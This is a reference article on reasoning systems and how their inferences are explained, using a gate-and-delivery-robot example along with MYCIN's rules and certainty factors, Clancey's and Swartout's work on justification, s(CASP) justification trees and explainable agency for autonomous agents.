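# Reasoning systems and explainable inference in autonomous machines

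## What is a reasoning system, and what counts as explaining its inference?

A reasoning system is software that derives conclusions from stored knowledge by stated steps of inference. The first such programs proved theorems in logic. Expert systems came next and were the first to find much practical use. Each encoded a specialist's knowledge of a narrow field, such as choosing antibiotics (MYCIN, from the 1970s, is a famous example) or tracing faults in an aircraft. Similar software now applies business rules, draws up schedules and picks actions for robots.

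A reasoning system's knowledge and inference steps are explicit, so it can in principle report how it reached a decision. This matters most for autonomous machines, which act without a person approving each action. But people mean several things by "explanation", and a report that is accurate in one sense can be useless in another.

### Knowledge base, working facts, inference engine

The knowledge base holds the facts, rules or model the system uses. The working facts describe the case at hand. The inference engine is the program that applies the knowledge base to the case. Electropedia's *inference engine* (2013) defines it as the component that "applies inference rules to draw conclusions". *Fundamentals of expert systems* has the same three levels but calls the working facts "working memory". Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, described wide agreement that designers should keep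 the knowledge base separate from the engine. This separation lets an engineer correct one rule without rewriting the program and lets an explanation point to a particular rule.

A trained neural network has no such parts, but it can still infer under the definition in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard. The standard defines inference as reasoning from known premises to conclusions and allows raw data as a premise, so a network that turns camera pixels into a steering command is inferring. The two kinds of system differ in how they hold knowledge. In the standard's terms, symbolic AI manipulates symbols by explicitly defined rules, while subsymbolic AI relies on an implicit encoding of information. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial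 intelligence system* (2025) makes a similar distinction based on where the knowledge comes from. Human experts encode the rules and facts of a knowledge-based system, whereas a deep learning system learns its features from raw data.

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and it often has billions of them. An engineer could log every multiplication between the pixels and the steering command. The log would be a complete record of how the command was computed, but no line in it would correspond to "the gate is closed".

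### Three rules at a closed gate

Take a robot delivering a parcel to an apartment building. Its short route runs through a courtyard gate, and the robot follows that route unless its inference engine derives an instruction to leave it. A switch on the gate radios "open" or "closed" to the robot. The knowledge base has three rules:

1. If the gate sensor reads "closed", the gate is closed.
2. If the gate is closed and the robot has no entry code, the short route is blocked.
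3. If the short route is blocked, take the long route.

There are two working facts: the sensor reads "closed", and the robot has no entry code.

Forward chaining starts from the facts. The engine compares them with the rules' conditions and finds that rule 1 applies, so it adds "the gate is closed" to the working facts. Now both conditions of rule 2 hold, and the engine adds "the short route is blocked". That satisfies rule 3, and the robot turns toward the long route. At each step, the engine has a rule "if A then B" and A, and concludes B. In a larger rule base, several rules may apply at once, so the engine needs a policy for choosing which to use first.

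Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion and looks for support. Suppose the conclusion is that the robot should take the long route. Rule 3 would establish this if the short route is blocked, and Rule 2 would establish the blockage if the gate is closed and the robot has no code. Rule 1 would establish that the gate is closed from a sensor reading. The engine therefore checks the sensor and searches the robot's memory for a code to determine whether the rules support taking the long route.

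Forward and backward chaining give the same result here, but they differ in how many other rules they apply. If the knowledge base also had a hundred rules about weather and battery charge, a forward-chaining engine would apply every one whose conditions held, while a backward-chaining engine would skip any rule irrelevant to the question.

### Reasoning over a model

Rule 3 contains a judgment somebody made in advance, that going around is better than waiting. A system can instead use a model to predict what each action would lead to, and compare the outcomes when it has to act. ISO/IEC use the term "planning" for this sort of process, which means composing a sequence of available actions to reach a specified goal.

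Suppose the robot's model includes a street map, travel times and the hours at which the caretaker opens the gate, and its goal is to reach the door as early as possible. The gate will open in 25 minutes and the door is 2 minutes beyond it, so the robot would arrive in 27 minutes if it waited. The long route takes 12 minutes, so the robot goes around, as the rule-following robot would. But if the caretaker were due in 5 minutes, the planning robot would wait and arrive in 7, while the rule-following robot would still take the 12-minute detour because nobody had written a rule for that case.

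The drawbacks of this flexibility are that the model's predictions can be wrong and its explanations have to mention things that never happened. For example, "The long route takes 12 minutes" explains very little without the robot's goal and the 27 minutes for the option it rejected.

### Trace, justification and after-the-fact story

A *trace* is a record of the steps a system took to reach a conclusion. For the robot with the three rules, the trace lists the sensor reading, the missing code, and rules 1, 2 and 3 in the order the engine applied them.

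A *justification* gives reasons for believing the premises, which a trace usually omits. Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, compared this to baking, where a cook can follow a recipe successfully without knowing why it includes baking powder. Swartout worked on a program that advised physicians on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The program could report that it set a reduction factor of 0.75 when a patient's blood calcium was above 10, but not the medical reason. High calcium, like digitalis itself, makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker. The programmers needed that fact to write the code, but the program could run without it. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows using the program asked for such reasons. One wanted to know why it recommended temporarily reducing the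 dose, which was because the patient had surgery coming up and surgery can increase sensitivity to the drug.

Southwick shows the same gap with a car that has broken down. The trace records that the engine spluttered and that the filter may be at fault when an engine splutters. It leaves out the underlying reason, which is that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburetor. A driver who hears only the trace has to trust that spluttering and filters are linked.

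An *after-the-fact story* is an account that a person or machine composes after the decision. *Rationalization* (2017) openly proposes this as a technique. Its system translates the states and actions of a program playing the video game *Frogger* into the kind of explanation a human player might give, trading some accuracy for speed and natural-sounding language. A story for the delivery robot might be, "It saw the gate was shut and went around to save time." This sounds right, but none of the three rules concerns saving time, so the story adds a motive that wasn't part of the inference.

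An explanation can be good even if it doesn't retrace the original reasoning. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, separates the line of reasoning that a system followed from a line of explanation that another process builds later. Wick points out that human experts similarly forget many of their own steps and fill the gaps with related knowledge, some of it from textbooks. This freedom may be part of why their explanations are good, but it can mislead listeners who take the line of explanation for the line of reasoning. Readers may make the same mistake with a language model's chain of thought, the text it writes as working before its answer.

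### Four tests

An explanation can go wrong in ways that have little to do with one another, so it helps to ask whether it is faithful, whether it is sufficient, whether its premises are warranted, and whether it is usable. This four-part division is this reference's own, and other writers divide the subject differently. Moore and Paris (1991) listed nine requirements in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*. Fidelity came first, and much of the rest concerned dialogue with the user, such as answering follow-up questions and taking account of what the user already knows.

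A **faithful** explanation names what actually produced the decision, as the robot's trace does and the story about saving time does not. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation. They also argue that people's ratings of explanations can't measure faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

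We can test an explanation by interfering with the system. If we delete rule 2 and run the case again, the robot heads for the gate, and a faithful explanation has to change accordingly. If the printout still mentions a missing code, it came from somewhere other than the inference. This happens easily when programmers attach ready-made sentences to parts of a program because, as Swartout noted, anyone can change the program without changing the sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a parallel result for neural networks from Adebayo and colleagues (2018). If a method gives the same explanation after someone has randomized the network's weights, it explains nothing about the network.

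Jacovi and Goldberg think faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the process it describes must leave something out. A trace that the engine records as it runs is near the top of that scale, but they would still want evidence that it is faithful. Researchers considered attention mechanisms, the parts of a network that weight some inputs more heavily than others, inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on this.

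An explanation is **sufficient** if its stated reasons E, together with the system's rules R, entail the decision D (R ∪ E ⊨ D). For example, "The sensor read 'closed' and the robot had no code" is sufficient to explain why the robot did not go through the gate. "The gate was closed" is not sufficient, because a robot with a code would have gone through. The shorter explanation is still faithful in what it states, since the closed gate contributed to the decision.

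The reverse can happen as well. Imagine a fourth rule that sends robots the long way after 9 p.m., and a robot that arrives at ten. If the engine stops once the gate rules have settled the matter, the late hour is sufficient for the decision but had nothing to do with it. (Machine learning researchers also use "sufficiency" for a statistical score, based on how a model behaves when its input contains only the features that an explanation ranks highest. The logical sense used here is stricter.)

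Premises are **warranted** if there is good reason to believe them beyond the fact that the system used them. Suppose the switch on the gate jams on Monday and the caretaker reports it on Tuesday. On Wednesday the gate is open, but the sensor reads "closed" and the robot takes the long route. Its explanation is that the sensor read "closed", that the robot had no code, and that rules 1 to 3 then call for the long route. This explanation is faithful, because the engine used those facts and rules, and sufficient, because they guarantee the decision. But after Tuesday's report nobody has good reason to believe rule 1 at this gate, and a more detailed trace would still rely on it.

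A conclusion can be warranted and still be false. If the switch had passed an inspection on Wednesday morning and jammed at noon, rule 1 would have given a false result that everyone had good reason to trust, and it would be harder to blame anyone for the detour. Warrant also depends on the source of the premise. If a camera and a neural network that labels images "open" or "closed" replaced the switch, the robot's trace would begin with the network's label. Whether to believe that label would depend on how often the network gets gates wrong, which can't be determined from the three rules.

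A **usable** explanation is one its recipient can follow and act on, for example to find an error or contest a decision. Southwick proposed much the same measure, the ability to act on a system's conclusion or refute it, and warned that some explanations leave users happy with a conclusion without giving them the means to challenge it. A list of rule numbers would not help a resident waiting for the parcel, but "The robot has no code for your gate" would, because the resident can supply the code.

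However, an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with a tool that highlights supposedly important words. The tool highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to distrust the classifier's output when punctuation is highlighted, and they would make better decisions without learning anything about how the classifier works.

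Many of the questions people ask about a decision are comparisons. A contrastive explanation answers "why this and not that?" For example, the planning robot took the long route instead of waiting because its model predicted arrival in 12 minutes by the long route and 27 if it waited. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. For example, the robot would have gone through the gate if it had held an entry code. Wick's report on a 1993 workshop mentions expert-system researchers' "why-not" and "what-if" explanations. An engineer can check a counterfactual about the robot by changing one working fact and running the engine again.

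### Who is asking

Whether an explanation is usable depends on who receives it, and papers group these people differently. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) counts an insurance company's staff, director and clients all as "users" of the tool that prices policies. That seems too broad, as the client may never see the tool. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) adopts a grouping by Langer and colleagues that separates affected parties from developers, users and deployers.

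If the robot in the Wednesday example with the jammed switch knocks over a cyclist on the long route, the engineer who maintains it will want the full trace, with rule numbers and raw sensor values, to find what to repair. Traces suit this reader best. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) judged existing explanation facilities far more appropriate for engineers doing maintenance than for end users, because they offered little more than the detailed steps.

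The operator has perhaps a dozen robots to watch and a few seconds for each. The message "Gate reads closed, no code, going around" is enough to decide whether to step in, and reading the full trace would slow that decision.

The resident whose parcel is late did not choose the system and may know nothing about how it works, and this is even more true of the cyclist. Both need to know what happened to them, whether it was a mistake and how to contest it. *Information That Matters* (2024), which studied what people without AI training want to know about automated decisions that could affect them, concludes that current explanations rarely meet such needs.

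An investigator, who may be acting under a law that gives people a right to an explanation, needs records that can withstand challenge. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that regulators and auditors often require rigorous documentation, which can conflict with the simplicity that end users want. Here the investigator would ask for the trace, the version of the rules in force that day and the time of each sensor reading. But the most important document is the caretaker's report from Tuesday, which the robot never had.

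## How does a rule-based system explain a conclusion?

MYCIN is a good example because its builders published so much of it. Researchers at Stanford University wrote the program in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections, and a 1984 book, *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, contains its rules, arithmetic and dialogues with users. MYCIN had to decide which bacteria were causing disease, work out what they probably were if the laboratory hadn't identified them, and choose drugs.

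MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the LISP code for the rule the program was working on. The group then realized that an English version would show a physician why the program was asking a question. Randall Davis turned this into the commands WHY and HOW, which later expert systems copied.

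### Rules, goals and the history tree

A MYCIN rule has a premise of one or more clauses and a conclusion with a number called a *certainty factor*. Certainty factors run from −1 (disproved) to 1 (certain), and 0 means either that there is no evidence or that the evidence balances out. RULE009, for example, concludes with a certainty factor of 0.8 that an organism is *Neisseria* if it is round and tests negative on the Gram stain, a dye test that divides bacteria into two broad groups. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes a version with 200 rules, and the program had almost 500 by 1978.

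The rule authors built every rule from a library of 60 basic parts, each with its own English template. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) points out that the program could therefore translate a new rule without anyone writing a description of it. This helps keep explanations faithful, because the English comes from the same data structure that the inference engine runs, so an engineer who changes the rule also changes the explanation.

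Programmers wrote the routines that explain why MYCIN tried or skipped a rule based on their own understanding of the inference engine. Because these routines do not read the engine's code, a later change to the engine could have made the explanations wrong without anyone noticing.

MYCIN reasons by backward chaining. A consultation starts when the program tries to apply RULE092, which recommends treatment if some organism requires it. The program then looks up the rules for deciding whether an organism requires treatment. Under RULE090, organisms associated with significant disease require treatment, so the program next checks whether the organism is significant. One rule for determining significance depends on whether the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule can infer where a sample came from, so the program prompts the physician for this information.

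MYCIN prompts the physician for laboratory results and applies its rules only if the physician doesn't know them. For matters that even a clinician has to infer, such as whether an organism is a contaminant, it applies its rules first. Because most of these rules supply only partial evidence, MYCIN generally tries every rule relevant to a value before using that value, whereas the delivery robot's engine can stop once the gate rules have determined the route.

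As MYCIN runs, it builds a trace called a *history tree*. Each node is a goal, such as finding the identity of ORGANISM-1, and records the questions MYCIN asked and the rules it tried. If a rule failed, the node records which clause failed. If a rule needed another fact, MYCIN adds the goal of finding that fact as a child node.

Scott and colleagues print part of such a tree, with the organism's identity at the top, its category below that, and then whether the infection came from a hospital. A reader can catch what seems to be an error in the figure only because the tree is so specific. It marks RULE009 as having failed at clause 1, which requires a negative Gram stain, but in the accompanying dialogue the stain is negative and the organism is rod-shaped, so the rule should have failed at clause 2.

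### A physician asks WHY and HOW

At question 15 of the dialogue, MYCIN asks whether the patient acquired the infection with ORGANISM-1 in a hospital. The physician types WHY. The program first expands this into a full question, asking why it is important to determine this, and then prints RULE037, separating the clauses it has already established from the one it still has to determine. It has established that the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). It still has to determine whether the infection was acquired in a hospital. If it was not, the rule concludes that there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

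Typing WHY again moves one level up the tree. The program needs the category to determine the organism's identity, so it prints RULE003, which links the two. The physician could keep typing WHY up to the goal of recommending treatment.

The HOW command moves down MYCIN's chain of reasoning, from a conclusion to what supports it. When the physician asks how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative, it cites RULE027, which gave certainty factors of 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (growing only without oxygen). When the physician asks how it established that the Gram stain is negative, MYCIN answers "You said so" and refers to question 11.

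That last reply traces the program's inferences back to an answer the physician gave. The explanation above it is faithful, since the engine did use those rules and that answer. But the premise may be unwarranted if the laboratory stained the slide improperly, and MYCIN has no information about that.

The rule's number doesn't always identify the same text. Shortliffe's chapter, which condenses part of a 1976 book, contains a different version of RULE037. That version requires the organism to be aerobic and has no clause about a hospital.

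### How certain is the conclusion?

The printed dialogue ends before the physician answers question 15, but Shortliffe's chapter supplies the method for working out what would follow. Suppose the physician answers "no", and that this answer, the Gram stain and the rod shape are all certain. The only doubtful clause is the one from RULE027, at 0.8. MYCIN treats a premise as being as certain as its weakest clause, and multiplies that value by the strength of the rule:

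0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

The program would conclude that the organism is one of the Enterobacteriaceae, with a certainty of 0.64. If the weakest clause had had a certainty of 0.2 or below, the rule would have failed.

Now suppose that a second rule, invented for this example, contributes 0.5 to the same conclusion. When two positive pieces of evidence, x and y, support one conclusion, MYCIN combines them as x + y(1 − x):

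0.64 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.82

The first rule's result, 0.64, is 0.36 short of certainty, and the second rule closes half of that gap, which gives 0.82. Applying the rules in the opposite order, starting from 0.5 and closing 64% of the remaining gap, also gives 0.82. The total never exceeds 1.

A published answer about *E. coli* shows the same process with real rules. The physician had suggested *E. coli* at 0.3, and three rules then raised the total to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74. MYCIN prints these running totals but not what each rule added. Working backward through the formula gives contributions of about 0.24, 0.15 and 0.42, so RULE003, the last of the three, mattered most. A physician challenging the conclusion would want to start with that rule, but would need some algebra to identify it.

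The formula for two positive values stayed the same throughout the project, but the treatment of conflicting evidence changed. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the book, explains why. The original method subtracted the total evidence against a conclusion from the total evidence for it. If eight or nine rules had brought a conclusion to 0.999, a single opposing rule at 0.8 would lower it to 0.199, below the threshold of 0.2. From about 1977, the program instead combined values of opposite sign by dividing their sum by 1 minus the smaller of their absolute values. With this formula, the same opposing rule leaves the conclusion at about 0.99. In the example above, opposing evidence of 0.5 would reduce 0.82 to 0.64, whereas the old method would have reduced it to 0.32.

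According to the same chapter, most certainty factors mix likelihood with costs and benefits, so they aren't probabilities, even though they look like them. The rule about burn patients gives extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, in part because it often causes fatal infections and resists common antibiotics. A physician who reads "strongly suggestive evidence" will probably think it describes only how likely the organism is, but the number behind the phrase also reflects how dangerous it would be to miss the organism.

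The result can also depend on whether an author writes several rules or combines them into one, even when the two versions are equivalent in ordinary logic. If A, B and C each support D at 0.5 and all three are true, three separate rules bring D to 0.875, while the single rule "if A or B or C, then D", also at 0.5, brings it only to 0.5.

In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact strength of a rule matters by rerunning ten meningitis cases with the strengths of all MYCIN's rules rounded to coarser scales. With only the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the treatment in none. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. MYCIN's chains of inference are short, and one drug often covers many organisms, so rounding affected its treatment advice less than its diagnoses. Ten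 cases is a small test, but it suggests that a physician shouldn't read much into the difference between 0.7 and 0.8.

Victor Yu, who was writing MYCIN's meningitis rules, gave some of them strengths as low as 0.05, expecting them to add up. In emails from February 1976 that the chapter reprints, Clancey objected that such rules succeed only together and that what they jointly express ought to be a single rule. Weak rules are also a problem for explanation. MYCIN could print any one of them accurately, but the physician would see a reason that falls below the program's own threshold for treating something as known.

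### Why not streptococcus?

MYCIN can also explain why it did not reach a conclusion. In one exchange, the physician asks why it ruled out streptococcus for ORGANISM-1. The program searches for rules that could have concluded "streptococcus", finds only RULE033, and reports that this rule did not succeed. When the physician asks about that rule, MYCIN answers that clause 2, which requires a round organism, was already known to be false. The physician then asks why the organism isn't round and learns that it is definitely a rod, which excludes every other shape.

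MYCIN may leave a rule unused for reasons other than a false clause. It reports that it never tried RULE178, which would have helped to show that a blood sample came from a sterile source, because it had already established that with certainty. It rejected RULE112 because using it would have been circular. The program needed the organism's category to find its identity, and RULE112 needed the identity to find the category. On request, MYCIN prints the full chain of circular reasoning.

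These are contrastive explanations, and they are easy to produce because the engine has already recorded each failure in the history tree. They are weaker as counterfactual explanations. The streptococcus answer names one false clause of RULE033. If another clause was also false, MYCIN would still not conclude streptococcus after the physician corrected the organism's shape, and the physician could not have known that from the explanation. To find out what would have been enough, the physician has to change the answer they entered and rerun the program, which MYCIN allows.

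### The tetracycline rule

*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) describes GUIDON, a tutoring program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. Clancey had expected MYCIN's explanation facility to work for teaching as well, and was surprised by how little it could help a student.

One MYCIN rule excludes tetracycline, an antibiotic, for patients under 8. MYCIN can apply this rule and display it as the reason for choosing another drug, but it can't explain why giving tetracycline to a six-year-old is wrong. The drug binds to minerals in growing bone and teeth and permanently discolors the teeth, which people don't want. The knowledge base contains none of this, and the program doesn't need it, because the steps from drug to discoloration are the same for every child.

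Swartout found the same gap in the digitalis program. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, give another example from MYCIN. For a serious *Pseudomonas* infection, the program recommends carbenicillin and a second drug but doesn't mention that the two work better together. A specialist already knows this, but a student might reasonably wonder whether one drug would be enough.

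Adding experts' reasons to the system is difficult. Clancey found that physicians often couldn't justify rules they believed, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting steps they normally go through. An explanation also has no natural stopping point. Each step in the tetracycline example rests on a finer one, and the explanation soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argues that an explanation can stop when it reaches a pattern the listener already accepts, such as "this drug causes an undesirable change in the body," which covers nausea and diarrhea as well as stained teeth.

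A reason can satisfy the listener and still be wrong. Medical students used to learn that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Biologists have since discredited that explanation, but Clancey considers it a useful memory aid. In terms of the four tests, it is usable but not warranted.

### Strategy, structure and support

Missing reasons were only part of the problem. MYCIN's rules also contain a plan for making a diagnosis, in a form that the program can follow but can't describe. RULE535 has five clauses:

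1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is older than 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five clauses hold, the rule suggests two bacteria that may be responsible. Only the alcoholism clause points to those bacteria, but WHY prints all five as if they were the same kind of evidence. The age clause keeps the program from asking whether a small child drinks. The opening clauses set the context, and their order makes MYCIN establish that the patient has meningitis before it considers whether the meningitis is bacterial. Swapping two clauses doesn't change the rule's logical meaning, but it can change which question MYCIN asks the physician first.

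Clancey could reconstruct the plan by listing MYCIN's goals in the order it achieves them. MYCIN determines whether there is an infection, then which broad kind, then whether it is bacterial, then which bacteria to treat. This is a sensible progression from the general to the specific, but no rule states it. Other parts of the order have no rationale. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it may ask about alcohol before steroids only because rule 535 comes before rule 543.

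Clancey divided the missing knowledge into three kinds. *Strategy* is a plan for ordering goals and hypotheses, such as considering common causes before unusual ones. *Structure* is the set of categories a strategy uses to find the relevant medical knowledge, such as a list of which causes of bacterial meningitis are common and which are unusual. *Support* justifies a rule and may be a causal process, a definition, a property of a class of organisms or an ordinary fact about the world.

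MYCIN's RULE543 shows how support, structure and strategy fit together. Under this rule, if a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking steroids, *E. coli* and two similar organisms may be responsible. The support is that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. The structure classes steroids as a factor that weakens a patient's defenses and these bacteria as unusual causes of meningitis. The strategy is to look for factors that widen the range of possible causes. A physician who asks "Why do you want to know about steroids?" might want any of these answers, but MYCIN can give only the rule.

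Clancey thought it would usually be a mistake to rewrite the rules so that the program reasons through every causal step. A doctor can rarely observe the route that bacteria took into the body and often infers it from the diagnosis, so a program that tried to establish each step first would be slow and would often get stuck. Experts skip these steps, and reason through them only in unusual cases or to check that everything fits. A justification and a trace will therefore normally be different documents, and a program that merged them would give the impression that it had reasoned about the immune system when it had only matched the word "steroids".

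### Keeping the reasons

Swartout's remedy was to record the reasons behind a program as they are used to write it. *XPLAIN* (1983) describes a system in which an automatic programmer writes the advice program. The automatic programmer refines an abstract goal, such as giving a drug safely, into smaller and smaller steps until it has working code. It draws on a *domain model*, which holds facts about the field, and on *domain principles*, which are general methods for achieving goals. XPLAIN records the refinement and generates its explanations from that record.

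For example, the digitalis program reduces the dose when a patient's blood calcium is high. The domain model holds the medical facts that the original program lacked about how calcium and digitalis affect the heart. A domain principle is, roughly, that if a drug has a dangerous effect and some finding makes that effect more likely, the program should check for the finding and lower the dose if it is present. The automatic programmer combines the facts and the principle to write the calcium check. If a physician later asks why the program checks calcium, the derivation shows which facts and principle led to the check.

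XPLAIN's approach is better than attaching a paragraph of medical background to each rule. Such a paragraph may have nothing to do with why the rule exists, whereas XPLAIN could not have produced the calcium check without the facts it cites. Its justification is therefore faithful to how the program was written, just as a trace is faithful to how the program ran. However, someone must state the facts and principles explicitly enough for a machine to write code from them, which is much more work than collecting rules. The domain model itself also still needs justification. If it is wrong about calcium, XPLAIN will write a faulty check and justify it with the same wrong facts.

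Clancey responded with NEOMYCIN, a reorganized version of MYCIN that separates strategy from medical facts. MYCIN already had a few *meta-rules*, which are rules about using other rules. For a pelvic abscess, one meta-rule put rules mentioning enterobacteriaceae before rules mentioning Gram-positive rods. Like the tetracycline rule, it left out its justification, which is that enterobacteriaceae are a more common cause of pelvic infections and that common causes should come first.

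NEOMYCIN's meta-rules name no diseases. One of them has the program pursue any unusual causes. It comes after the meta-rule for common causes, and a note marks this order as deliberate. When the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up "unusual causes" in its classification of diseases and finds three groups of bacteria to investigate. Like a physician, it asks whether anything has weakened the patient's defenses before it asks specifically about a low white blood cell count.

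General meta-rules made explanation harder in one respect, because a rule such as "pursue unusual causes" gives a physician very little information about a particular patient. MYCIN could explain itself by translating a rule into English. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, translating NEOMYCIN's rules did not produce useful explanations, and Diane Warner Hasling worked with Clancey on a version of WHY and HOW for NEOMYCIN. An answer has to fill in the general plan with the details of the case.

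Neither system determines how much to tell a particular user. Wallis and Shortliffe tried scoring each concept for complexity and asking users to rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. A user at level 3 who asks how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones is told that the gland raises calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If the user asks for more detail, the program adds bone breakdown and calcium in the urine. The program uses the same causal chain each time but skips the links it rates as too simple or too complicated for the user.

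### Can a justification be objective?

Clancey later doubted part of the original argument. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls having thought of support knowledge as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. He now saw it as a *design rationale*, an account of why the model's builders chose this rule over what they had before. People can find any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances change, so a useful rationale would record what went wrong when somebody used the previous version.

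The rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under 8 depends on a value judgment as well as a chemical fact. The drug discolors developing teeth, but withholding it also requires a judgment that stained teeth are worse than whatever happens without the drug. That judgment is easy to accept when another effective antibiotic is available. If a child has a dangerous infection that nothing else will treat, the same chemical fact no longer supports the rule. Clancey noted in 1982 that experts can break a rule in an unusual case because they can reason about its justification. The age cutoff is also less firm than a printed rule suggests, since the 1993 notes quote it as 7 instead of 8.

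Clancey seems right that no justification holds in all circumstances, but some justifications are still better than others. A justified rule needs a record of the conditions under which its writers thought it held. For example, a physician who knows that a rule assumes a safer drug is available can tell when to ignore it.

In the 1993 notes, Clancey also gives up the idea of the program as an expert handing down knowledge. As a young researcher, Clancey had labeled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but says a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know." If starting again, Clancey would ask students to defeat the program by finding real cases that it gets wrong and explaining why.

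### Justification trees in answer set programming

WHY and HOW spread to logic programming early. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* cites work by Clark and McCabe in 1982 on building both commands in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of logical rules. Joaquín Arias, Manuel Carro, Gopal Gupta and colleagues introduced a current descendant, s(CASP), in 2018. It runs programs in *answer set programming*, a style of logic programming whose rules can include exceptions. "Not P" in such a rule means that the program cannot establish P, and an answer set is a collection of conclusions that are consistent with one another under all the rules.

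Most answer set solvers first fill in every rule with every object it could apply to, then search for complete answer sets. This makes it hard to explain why a particular conclusion is in the set. s(CASP) starts from the question and works backward, as MYCIN did, and its proof becomes a *justification tree*. The conclusion is at the top, the conditions that established it are below, and each branch ends in facts or in conditions for which there is no evidence.

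Suppose a program has these two rules:

1. A drug is suitable if it works against the infection and is not ruled out.
2. Tetracycline is ruled out if the patient is under 8 and there is no evidence that every safer drug has failed.

For a six-year-old, the tree for "tetracycline is not suitable" contains three reasons: the patient is 6, 6 is less than 8, and there is no evidence that every safer drug has failed. A doctor who knows that the safer drugs have failed can see which entry to correct.

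MYCIN would have answered the same question by naming a clause at which a rule failed. s(CASP) instead proves the negative answer. From each set of rules for a conclusion, it automatically derives *dual rules* that state when the conclusion does not hold. If five rules could have made the drug suitable, a proof that it is unsuitable has to show that all five fail, and the proof tree shows how each one does. This makes the negative answer sufficient as well as faithful.

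The rules also have a mathematical meaning that doesn't depend on the program that runs them. Putting the age clause after the alcoholism clause might slow the search, or even keep it from finishing, but it can't change which conclusions follow. A plan for diagnosis that is only implied by the order of the clauses therefore can't alter the answer. The tree won't describe a good plan, though, unless somebody has written one down, as Clancey did for NEOMYCIN.

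The author likewise decides whether to include support. Teeth don't appear in the tree above, but the author could replace the second rule with several, writing that tetracycline discolors developing teeth and that a drug with a lasting harmful effect is ruled out while a safer one is available. The discoloration would then appear in the tree because the program would use it in its reasoning.

Programmers can make s(CASP) trees readable by attaching an English sentence to each kind of statement. They write these sentences by hand, and the prover does not use them, so Swartout's warning about ready-made text applies here too. A proof can be correct while its English translation is out of date.

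## How does an autonomous agent explain an action?

An explanation of an agent's action has to include its goal, the other options it had, and why it ranked the chosen one above them. Facts and rules are enough to explain a conclusion such as "tetracycline is not suitable", but an action also depends on what the agent is trying to achieve. For example, two robots with the same map and sensor readings may take different routes if one has to arrive early and the other has to save its battery.

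Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, notes that older agents built for military missions recorded their decisions and linked each action to an objective, but did not explain why one activity was preferable to another.

### What should an agent report?

In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) introduced the term *explainable agency* for an agent's general ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them. Their typical example is a robot that receives instructions, carries out a long mission with little human contact, and then answers a supervisor's questions at a debriefing.

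They say such an agent should do four things. It should explain the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered and what it expected from each. It should report the actions it carried out, in as much detail as the listener needs. When events departed from the plan, it should explain how it adapted and, if asked, what would have worked better. It should do all this in terms people already use, such as beliefs and goals.

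MYCIN's history tree covered one consultation, but a mission involves many more decisions, and the supervisor may ask about any of them hours later. Langley and colleagues therefore want the agent to have an *episodic memory* that records the states and options it considered, the values it gave them, what happened when it acted, and any surprises that made it change its plan. The agent has to save the rejected options when it makes the decision. If the delivery robot keeps only the route it took, any later account of the routes it turned down is a reconstruction. Langley argues that an after-the-fact story should not count as an explanation, which rules out agents whose decision procedures nobody can interpret.

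In 2017, Langley and colleagues knew of no system with all four abilities, though they thought most of the necessary technology existed.

### Beliefs, desires and a tree of plans

A *BDI agent* already stores much of what it needs to explain an action. It chooses actions based on explicit beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has adopted). Its programmer writes the plans in advance and gives each one a condition for when the agent may use it.

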